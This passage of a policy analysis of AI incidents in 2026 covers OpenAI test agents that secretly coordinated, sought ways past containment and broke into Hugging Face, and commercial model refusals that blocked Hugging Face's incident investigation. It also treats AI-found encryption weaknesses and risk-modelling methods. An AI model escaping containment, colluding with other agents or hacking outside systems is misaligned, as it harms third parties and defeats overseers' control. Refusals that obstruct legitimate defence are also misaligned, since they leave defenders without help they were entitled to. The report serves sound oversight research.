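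On 27 June, the on-call staff traced the alert to agents using the message board, so some responders knew about it a week before the outage. Staff therefore failed to share the information within the security response as well as between research and security. Sharing it might not have been enough, since the staff who had it on 27 June let the test continue. They also needed a rule that unauthorised contact between agents was a reason to stop.

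OpenAI accepts that it missed chances to respond earlier, though its wording varies. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day says they "should have". Neither document names the team that made the first sighting or explains whom it told. A commentary on the report, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticizes it for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the team in May raised an alarm that others ignored or saw no reason to raise one.

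### A danger already on the lists

The EU's code of practice and the British science department's AI risk register had both already included loss of control before the attack. OpenAI's own 2025 warning, about models that could hack their way past its controls, was even closer to what happened.

But OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards for such models applied only to wide use inside the company. Only a few employees used the research model, so the rule may not have covered it, whatever the model's cybersecurity rating. That would be a scope gap, because the rule seems to have been based on the assumption that danger grows with the number of staff who use a model, while here it came from the number of agents running in a test.

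The cybersecurity category prompted OpenAI to test its models. Its thresholds described what a model could do, but not which behaviour during a test should make staff stop the test. The category therefore meets half of the standard used for these events. It had an owner and prompted action, but not the action that would have prevented the harm.

The break-in may also have been better evidence of the models' abilities than their test scores were. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI itself found that a different model, Astra, might have reached that threshold.

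### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

OpenAI had loosened its safeguards for the models that attacked Hugging Face, but similar safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigation. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

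Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is *open-weight*, meaning anybody can download and run it. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It finished in hours work that would usually take days.

OpenAI's safeguards against hacking also interfered with the METR and Redwood investigators' analysis until the company gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards, which the investigators describe as crucial. They could ask for this access because they were already working inside OpenAI, but a company in the middle of an emergency may not know whom to ask.

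Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures, and advised defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready beforehand. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the leading commercial models dangerous to rely on during an attack. His business depends on open models, but the refusals are still a problem.

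How much harm they did is less clear, because Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. It had a capable alternative and the hardware to run it, but a hospital or a small water company might have neither.

Removing the safeguards for everyone would help attackers too, so the better remedy is to identify defenders and let them past the safeguards. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), said no leading AI company offered incident responders a verified way to do this. OpenAI does have a programme that gives approved defenders wider access, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. But a company that applies during a break-in may get access too late.

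Blocking the requests hindered another company's cyber defence, but an assessor who looked only at misuse would probably count it as a success, because the safeguards stopped a model from handling attack code. Misuse and cyber defence are separate categories, so this is another interaction gap. A developer that measures only how many dangerous requests its models refuse would not find it.

### Alignment, security or governance

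CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarizes OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The security company Recorded Future disagrees with that emphasis in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Its analysts accept that the agents' independence was new, but say that most of the techniques were familiar from attacks by people. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered led nowhere. The analysts also accept that OpenAI may have needed to remove safeguards to measure the models' ability, but argue that it should then have relied more on other controls, such as strict isolation, live monitoring and automatic shutdown.

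The argument is strong, even though it comes from a company that sells security services. Narayan, the British minister for AI, took a similar view of the summer's incidents. OpenAI's security staff had the duty and the means to stop the tests on 27 June and again on 5 July. On this view, the existing risk category was good enough, and whoever was responsible for it made a mistake.

OpenAI treated the problem as an ordinary security fault on 5 July, and the repair held for about two days. OpenAI had restarted the tests with a new copy of the same service, so a more thorough repair might have lasted. But the staff had little reason to demand one unless they knew that the agents had been looking for ways out for weeks, so making a good security decision required knowledge about alignment.

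Isolation also cannot protect systems that an agent has permission to reach. A customer's agent may need the internet and several passwords to do its job, so its behaviour matters more than its isolation. OpenAI's more than hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but the number of agents also matters. As a rough illustration, if 700 out of 20,000 agents would join an attack, a hundredfold cut would still leave seven.

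Other critics think OpenAI has made too little of the alignment problem. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the company wrongly sees its problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI's own remedies address both containment and alignment, with stronger isolation and new training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken. Recorded Future's word, "governance", best describes the missed warnings, but it does not explain why hundreds of agents joined the attack. Better training for the agents would not have helped the staff on call know when to stop a test.

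### Thirty minutes to stop a test

OpenAI now says such behaviour does not "always fit neatly" into its older categories of safety and security incidents. It is adding a misalignment procedure to its incident plan. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must report, including unauthorised contact between agents and attempts to get around security boundaries. It will also set out which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it.

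OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on systems that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

On 27 June, staff knew that the alert was real but mistakenly judged it harmless. The new rule would stop them from continuing a test on those grounds after a top-level alert, but they might still do so after a lower-rated one. OpenAI was still working out the levels when it published its report.

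OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company tested the monitoring on an event it had already studied closely, and future agents may behave differently.

No rule in the United States clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in. Covino and colleagues find no federal duty to report on models that a company uses only internally, or on incidents that involve them. They think the break-in probably falls below the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. This is a threshold gap, because an event that does little damage can still be a serious warning. Even when these laws apply, they require little more than a summary.

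The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced it and OpenAI then came forward. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the company could probably have kept the matter private. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. It is unclear whether anyone broke the law. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking offences require a person to break in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

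In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act covers such tests. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the tests fall under the Act's research exemption. The argument seems stronger for the research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it succeeds for both, the Act would regulate a model once customers can use it, but not the earlier tests in which a company runs it with the fewest safeguards.

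## AI discoveries that weaken encryption, late 2026

Two announcements about AI and encryption are easy to confuse. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that its unreleased Claude models had found about lattices, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. Anyone can check these results, and they endanger no system today. On 2 December, American agencies warned that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries, which weaken encryption already in use. Those discoveries are secret, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are.

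### How encryption depends on hard problems

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks and city power grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Secure websites rely on *public-key* methods, which use a public key that anyone may know and a private key that only its owner holds. Working out the private key from the public one means solving a very hard mathematical problem.

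RSA, one of the two main methods on the web, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes longer. Real RSA keys use numbers of about 600 digits or more, and no publicly known method can split those in a useful time. The other main method, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem that is also easy in one direction and hard in the other.

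Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind encryption are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. A shortcut would be a common cause of failure because it would weaken every bank, ministry and phone whose encryption relies on that problem, even if their programmers had made no mistakes.

Experts have long expected large quantum computers to provide such a shortcut, but nobody has built one big enough. *Post-quantum cryptography* is a family of methods designed to withstand them, according to NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. These methods run on ordinary computers. Two of the American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as many-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard to navigate without one.

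### The lattice results

Anthropic's main result is an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for very large keys. On 16 November, two weeks before publication, the company gave its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts.

As a simplified illustration of the result, suppose that breaking a system of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then multiplies the attacker's work by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. If a new algorithm needs only n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling multiplies the work by

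2⁸¹ ÷ 2⁶⁴ = 2¹⁷ = 131,072

so larger keys add far less protection than designers had assumed.

The illustration leaves out other computing resources the attack would need, which are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a scale it calls "galactic". The older attacks need much less computation and are already far beyond practical reach. The American standards also keep n at 256 and add security by using more components, so they don't grow in the way that favours the new attack.

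Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The security firm Trail of Bits found no break in lattice-based cryptography (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

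CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether they can reduce the computation it needs enough to threaten the standards. Anthropic said it had become less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, which both standards use. Its other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

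### What the agencies said about the secret discoveries

The second announcement came from the White House's cyber office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government and protects its secrets. In a joint statement published by the NSA, they said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They added that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

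On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). It also told them to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites widely use. The two messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and a weakness that is impractical to exploit today may become practical. But the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) claimed more than the agency had said.

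On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the secret discovery was separate from Anthropic's lattice work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it "is new, and that discovery is valid". He also said there was "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

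NIST, which sets American civilian standards, issued a short statement that evening. It said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their plans and promised earlier dates for retiring older methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement seems to refer only to the published lattice research, and that NIST named no vulnerable algorithm.

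Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

None of them has said publicly which methods are weaker, by how much, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Several outsiders suspect that the weakened methods use elliptic curves. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common curve, was "broken". Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this.

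Even if Schneier's source is right, "broken" can mean only that an attack is faster than it should be. Attacking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if a discovery cut that to 2¹⁰⁰, but the attack would still take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. A cut to 2⁸⁰ would be an emergency, because the same computer could finish the attack in two weeks.

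### Is a new attack on a cipher a cyberattack?

AI companies usually present mathematical skill as a benefit, and cyber tests tend to measure other skills. For example, ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, required a model to exploit a weakness in a program. Someone who can break a cipher may not need to break into any computer, because they can copy encrypted data in transit and decrypt it elsewhere.

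The American agencies said that AI models' ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems had "real implications" for encryption. In one public example, researchers used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, to design slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. CIRG mentions these attacks in a footnote as separate from Anthropic's work. Tests for hacking skill are not designed to flag mathematical results like the refutation.

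OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can support either answer. An attack that needs little computing power and breaks a cipher used by banks everywhere could reach the framework's Critical threshold by opening an unprecedented route to severe harm. It could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which the tools of 2021 could not have done. The harm would also be hard to reverse, because nobody can recall data that an attacker has already copied.

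On the other hand, OpenAI tracks only dangers it can measure, and a test normally needs a known answer, which doesn't exist for weaknesses that nobody has found. Testers could use old ciphers that are already broken, but a model's training data may include the solutions. A mathematical shortcut may also be useless in practice, as the lattice attack is, and a threshold that counted every such result would trigger constant false alarms.

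A practical attack on a widely used cipher should count as a cyber danger, because OpenAI wrote its thresholds around severe harm, and a bank's customers suffer much the same harm whether the attacker exploits a software bug or a mathematical weakness. A purely theoretical attack should prompt closer study. But a company may not know whether an attack is practical until it has spent months improving it.

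Even a clear threshold would only partly help, because these frameworks control models. Once a model has found a weakness, pausing the model does not remove the danger, since a person who has the method can use it without the model. The company then has to protect the finding itself, which rules that assess what a model can do don't cover. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings and that they test their models' cryptographic skill before release, but neither connects those tests to a threshold in its framework.

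### From a proof to a bank account

The possible damage depends on a chain of events, and only part of it has happened:

| Link in the chain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model finds a weakness in encryption that people use | Happened |
| Someone turns the weakness into an affordable attack | Possible, with no public evidence that anyone has |
| Attackers read bank traffic or impersonate a bank | Possible, with no reported case |
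| Attackers read current government secrets | Possible, with no reported case |
| Spies collect encrypted data to read later | Already happening, according to the NSA |
| Spies decipher that stored data | Possible, with no reported case |

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to move quickly.

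If someone built an affordable attack, attackers could read bank customers' traffic, or work out a bank's private key and pretend to be the bank. Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their accounts, and expects the threat to remain a matter for national security. Governments are therefore the likelier first victims, since a hostile state could afford a very expensive attack on a few valuable secrets.

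Stored data is at risk even if the attack is years away. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to unlock it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Suppose a clinic sends a medical record today that should stay private for 20 years, and a practical attack arrives in 10. Anyone who copied the record in transit could then read it 10 years too soon, even if the clinic upgraded its encryption tomorrow.

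The warnings have had effects without any known attack. The value of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption. Soghoian worries that other organisations will panic and upgrade too hastily, which could take down important systems even without an attack.

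### Voluntary disclosure and government secrecy

The companies say they reported the weaknesses to the government promptly. VandeHei says the private conversations took place in the summer and that the companies also informed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

Neither company has cited a law or framework that required it to report. As in the Hugging Face case, no federal reporting duty seems to cover models used only internally. State laws on safety incidents probably wouldn't apply either, because an unpublished theorem has not yet harmed anyone. The disclosure therefore seems to have depended on the companies' judgement and their existing contacts with the government. That worked here, but a less careful company could have published the method or not reported it.

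Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Reuters' sources, though VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for such research, give the agency a "first look" at significant findings, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

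A reasonable argument for restrictions is that a foreign government could steal a working method from a company. But the NSA also breaks codes, and a first look would let it learn about weaknesses before the people who rely on the encryption do. The companies quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. CIRG wants AI companies to share their findings with cryptographers, including which systems resisted attack and how extensive the attacks were. Failed attacks are useful evidence of security, which outsiders would lose if all the work became secret.

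### Cryptographers already had a plan

Another field had prepared for this danger, which is the strongest reply to the idea that the risk lists missed it. The move to quantum-resistant encryption has been under way since about 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order to speed it up, and the NSA had announced further measures by 1 October. CIRG published its assessment the day the lattice papers appeared, and NIST and the NCSC responded within three days. Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice on the day it came out. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

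These plans meet the test used for the other events better than any of the AI lists do, because they existed beforehand, had owners and specified what organisations should replace. They were written for the threat from quantum computers, but the companies and the government recommend the same remedy for the new danger from AI. Britain's list of chronic risks covers only the effects of using encryption.

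The plans are weaker on timing. The public response took days, but the private conversations had begun months earlier, and organisations that didn't know about them had no new reason to hurry. The NCSC still asks organisations to upgrade their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what their models found, now aim to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. They may be able to move faster than a hospital or a ministry, and they also have to protect the findings. But while the size of the weakness remains secret, outsiders can't tell whether 2030 is soon enough.

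Moving everyone to one new method would also create a new common cause of failure, because a later discovery about structured lattices could weaken all the upgraded systems at once. CIRG therefore recommends combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one method. It also urges NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are slower.

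## Methods that look for links between risks

The 24 risks in the MIT repository make 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2) and 2,024 groups of three. A panel that spent an hour on each would need 2,300 hours, more than a full working year, without covering any larger groups. Nobody can study them all, so a method for finding links has to help people choose which combinations to examine.

Rating each risk separately avoids this problem but leaves out the links between risks. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of expert ratings, shows each of the 24 risks as a separate point. Its lines show how far safeguards would move a risk, not how one risk affects another.

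A link between two risks can make it much more likely that both happen. Suppose each has a 10% chance of happening within five years. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the first raises the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. A register would list each risk at 10% in either case.

The same mistake can occur within a single risk. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if an AI model that manages one step manages them all. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Dropping the assumption takes work, since a risk model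 with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs to consider and one with ten has 45.

### Following a danger from source to harm

*Pathway modelling* traces how a danger could develop step by step. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts with a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model that can help make one, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then maps the steps between them, which shows where someone could interrupt the chain.

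Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of placing it under one heading. The last column below, which is not Chin's, applies these dimensions to the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Dimension | Question | Weapons of mass destruction (Chin) | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did a person mean to cause harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Did the AI do something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Did something unwanted | Did something unwanted |
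| Entity | Did the danger come from people, AI or both? | People | AI |
| Polarity | Was one agent involved or several? | One | Several |
| Linearity | Was there a simple chain of causes, or did causes interact? | Simple chain | Causes interacted |
| Reach | Did the harm stay with those involved in the activity? | Yes | No |
| Order | Was the harm direct or a knock-on effect? | Direct | Direct |

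Chin's remedies for intentional harm include checking customers' identities and banning malicious users. A company that classifies the break-in as a cyberattack might try these, but they would not have helped. For risks that involve several agents, Chin suggests mapping how the agents interact, which is much closer to what OpenAI needed.

The dimensions still depend on judgement, as categories do. Chin classes the harm from weapons of mass destruction as mostly confined to those involved, which is hard to defend because the victims of a biological attack had no part in it.

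Other researchers quantify risk pathways. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online article, describes how a team sorted possible cyberattacks by attacker, target and method. With four cybersecurity experts, the team chose the nine scenarios it believed carried the most risk. It favoured attacks that had been common or that AI seemed likely to help most. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, but it could exclude an attack that nobody has seen or imagined.

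The modellers then estimate how often attacks occur, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose criminals attack an industry 20 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected loss rises to $40 million. An assessor who looked at only one of these effects would predict $20 million.

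A *Bayesian network* can represent more complicated links. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table that gives the chance of each effect for every combination of its causes. The tables grow quickly, from 8 probabilities for an effect with three yes-or-no causes to 1,024 for one with ten. The standard version also can't include loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. But *Quantitative AI risk assessment* points out that writing down the structure shows where experts disagree.

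There is little evidence that pathway models find dangers that category lists miss. Chin illustrates the method with six risks and a historical precedent for each, which shows that the method can be applied but does not compare it with any other. Modellers also tend to start from a danger that is already on a list. Chin chose risks that researchers commonly discuss, so the method could reveal new causes and consequences of those risks but would probably not identify risks that the lists omit.

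### Restarting the tests at OpenAI

Engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for aircraft, cars and railways. They start from the losses people want to avoid and look for decisions that could lead to them. They map who controls what, then examine how each instruction could be unsafe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that a loss can occur even when every component in the system works properly. This nearly happened when the data centres in Virginia left the grid as their owners had intended.

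The following illustration applies STPA's four steps to one decision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded a shared service, staff repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Because the analysis was done in hindsight, it shows how the method works but does not show that STPA would have prevented the break-in.

Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Here the loss is damage to another company, and the hazard is that agents run in a test environment too weak to contain them. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a safety rule that the tests may run only in an environment that can contain these agents.

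Next, analysts draw a diagram of who gives instructions and what information comes back to them. OpenAI's security staff could shut down the service, researchers ran the tests, and alerts and logs showed what the agents were doing. The most important gap in the diagram is who approved the restart. OpenAI's account of the outage gives the date of the restart but not the name or role of anyone who approved it. Analysts also record what each person believes about the system. The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board, so they believed they were dealing with a security weakness and a failed service.

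The third step considers four ways in which an instruction could be unsafe:

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Applied to restarting the tests |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it. | The tests never resume, and OpenAI releases a model without knowing how well it can hack. |
| Someone gives it in dangerous conditions. | The tests resume although nobody has checked that the repaired environment can contain the agents. |
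| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The tests resume before anyone compares the outage with what staff saw in May and June. |
| Its effect lasts too long or ends too soon. | The tests run for days without anyone reviewing the agents' behaviour. |

The first row matters because keeping the tests paused also carries a risk. An assessor who considered only the break-in would miss it.

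Finally, analysts ask how each unsafe instruction could arise. The person in charge may have the right information and still decide badly, as on 27 June, when on-call staff knew about the message board but let the test continue. The information may not reach that person, as happened after the outage. A correct instruction may also fail to take effect, for instance if staff withdraw a password but some running tests still accept it. Or it may take effect, but the system may respond unexpectedly. On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared password from new tests, blocked the weak points and restricted what agents could request, but the agents then found a different weakness.

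This analysis leads to the rule that a named person may restart the tests only after research and security staff have shared everything they saw and someone has used equally capable models to try to break out of the repaired environment. Under this rule, staff would have had to bring up the events of May even if they saw no connection with the outage.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have reviewed the decision. The review by METR and Redwood Research covered only events on or after the day the tests resumed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

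*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) set out a very similar rule in June 2026, a month before the break-in. The paper applied STPA to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change its software. Under the rule, if a model has outgrown its safeguards and caused losses, the company must not resume until it has validated the safeguards against the ability the model has shown.

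This is the best sign that STPA can identify such a danger in advance. But the rule was one of 24, and the researchers deliberately did not rank their findings. They studied everyday coding, not hacking tests, and their seven control actions include stopping an agent but not restarting one. The rule existed before the event but gave nobody at OpenAI a specific task, so it meets only half of the test used for the five events.

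### Two engineers and four major incidents

The only figure for how well STPA works comes from outside AI safety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports a pilot study at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google said that finding these defects at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

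That is a good result for a small amount of work. But the company that ran the pilot also estimated its benefits, and Mylius mentions no second team that looked for the same defects with an ordinary checklist, which might also have revealed some of them.

The study by Carlucci and colleagues is closer to the subject but did not measure whether its method succeeded. The researchers identified eight hazards and about 250 scenarios in which losses could occur, then condensed the scenarios into about 30 general types. They used a language model to suggest the scenarios and warn that this may have affected which ones they considered.

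The researchers used a related method to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety documents and the laws that apply to them. Their most useful finding was that four tasks had no named person or team: maintaining access rules, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these tasks privately, but if they have not, a list of dangers would not reveal the gaps.

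Carlucci and colleagues also considered how safeguards could weaken without any single failure. Staff might grant more exceptions to security rules, switch off alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more AI-written code in the same time. Each change could be reasonable, but together they would weaken several safeguards. The researchers worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this is happening anywhere.

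There seems to be no published trial comparing STPA with a category list for AI, so it is plausible but unproven that STPA finds more risks. A convincing trial would give two teams the same description of an AI company, have one use a category list and the other STPA, and later count how many real incidents each had anticipated. STPA may still improve on current practice, since Mylius found that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic method for finding hazards.

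### Systems that share a model or a supplier

*Common-cause analysis* looks for one fault that could affect several systems. A simple version starts with a table of what each system depends on, like this one for an invented bank:

| System | Supplier | AI model | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | Firm A | Model X | Credit records |
| Fraud detection | Firm B | Model X | Card payments |
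| Investment advice | Firm C | Model Y | Market prices |
| Credit card limits | Firm D | Model Z | Credit records |

A risk register usually covers one row, or system, at a time. Each system here has a different supplier, but the columns show what the systems share. If Model X fails, the bank loses both loan decisions and fraud detection. An error in the credit records would affect both loan decisions and card limits, even though they use different models.

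University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a report with Zurich Insurance Group that distinguishes concentration from correlation. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report uses "concentration" for dependence on the same provider, model or infrastructure, and "correlation" for separate systems failing in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. Correlation is harder to spot because there may be no outage and no common supplier. The report recommends that companies trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they could switch to an alternative.

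The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it is better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how often AI systems fail together. Its example of a shared dependency, the CrowdStrike outage that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, did not directly involve AI. European Central Bank researchers similarly found that AI could expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

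Experiments suggest that shared failures are real but easy to misinterpret. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared language models on 27,842 test items. The typical agreement between models was 0.498, where 0 is the level expected by chance. After Zinner adjusted for each item's difficulty, the remaining correlation was −0.018, practically zero. Most models had failed together because some questions were hard for all of them, not because they shared a hidden flaw.

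The pattern of failures also depended little on which developer made the models. Buying from two developers therefore does not guarantee that their models will fail independently. Joint failures became about 4.3 times as common in a stress test with severely conflicting instructions, so some conditions can make different models fail together.

*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) describes a second experiment in which eight AI set-ups tried to repair damaged records, with either the same damage for all eight or separate damage for each. The average failure rate barely changed between separate and shared damage, from 59.23% to 59.91%, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose by about half, from 4.59% to 6.98%. A company that monitored only the average would have missed this increase. The study used artificial data and did not meet its own criteria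 for confirming the result, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Separating sources from harms

Many lists mix harms, such as discrimination, with sources of harm, such as unclear responsibility, which can lead to many different harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists the two separately. It draws on 86 documents, selected from 1,781, and identifies 13 kinds of large-scale risk (including risks to democracy and the economy) and 50 sources. The sources include gaps in knowledge, harms that are hard to notice, and small effects that accumulate.

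The researchers conclude that these risks rarely have a single source. Separate lists of sources and risks let an official take one source and ask which of the 13 risks it could contribute to. The lists overlap, however, because weak governance appears on both. The taxonomy also records what academics have written, with no assessment of whether it is plausible.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study harms that emerge when AI agents interact and that examining each agent alone would not explain. They developed two scenarios, about an electricity grid and social welfare. In the first, trading agents copy one another and make prices unstable, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Agents also develop ways of communicating that nobody planned.

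That study described the general mechanism in December 2025, five months before OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages. But its scenario was about an electricity grid, so it gave OpenAI's staff no particular reason to check a service for installing software.

### What the modellers dispute

The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* did not settle which kind of model to use, so two groups studying the same danger with different diagrams may produce results that are hard to compare. Participants also doubted whether very detailed models are worthwhile when data are scarce. A detailed model can include more links, but each link needs an estimate, and the result may look more accurate than it is.

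A model of nine scenarios also leaves out every other scenario, so its estimate of total risk may be only a lower bound. A company can still use that estimate to help choose between safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe enough to release.

Nobody can fully check these models either, because the AI catastrophes they describe have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Researchers can test individual steps, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Carlucci and colleagues think even this approach fails for loss of control, because there is no accepted way to divide it into measurable steps and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate.

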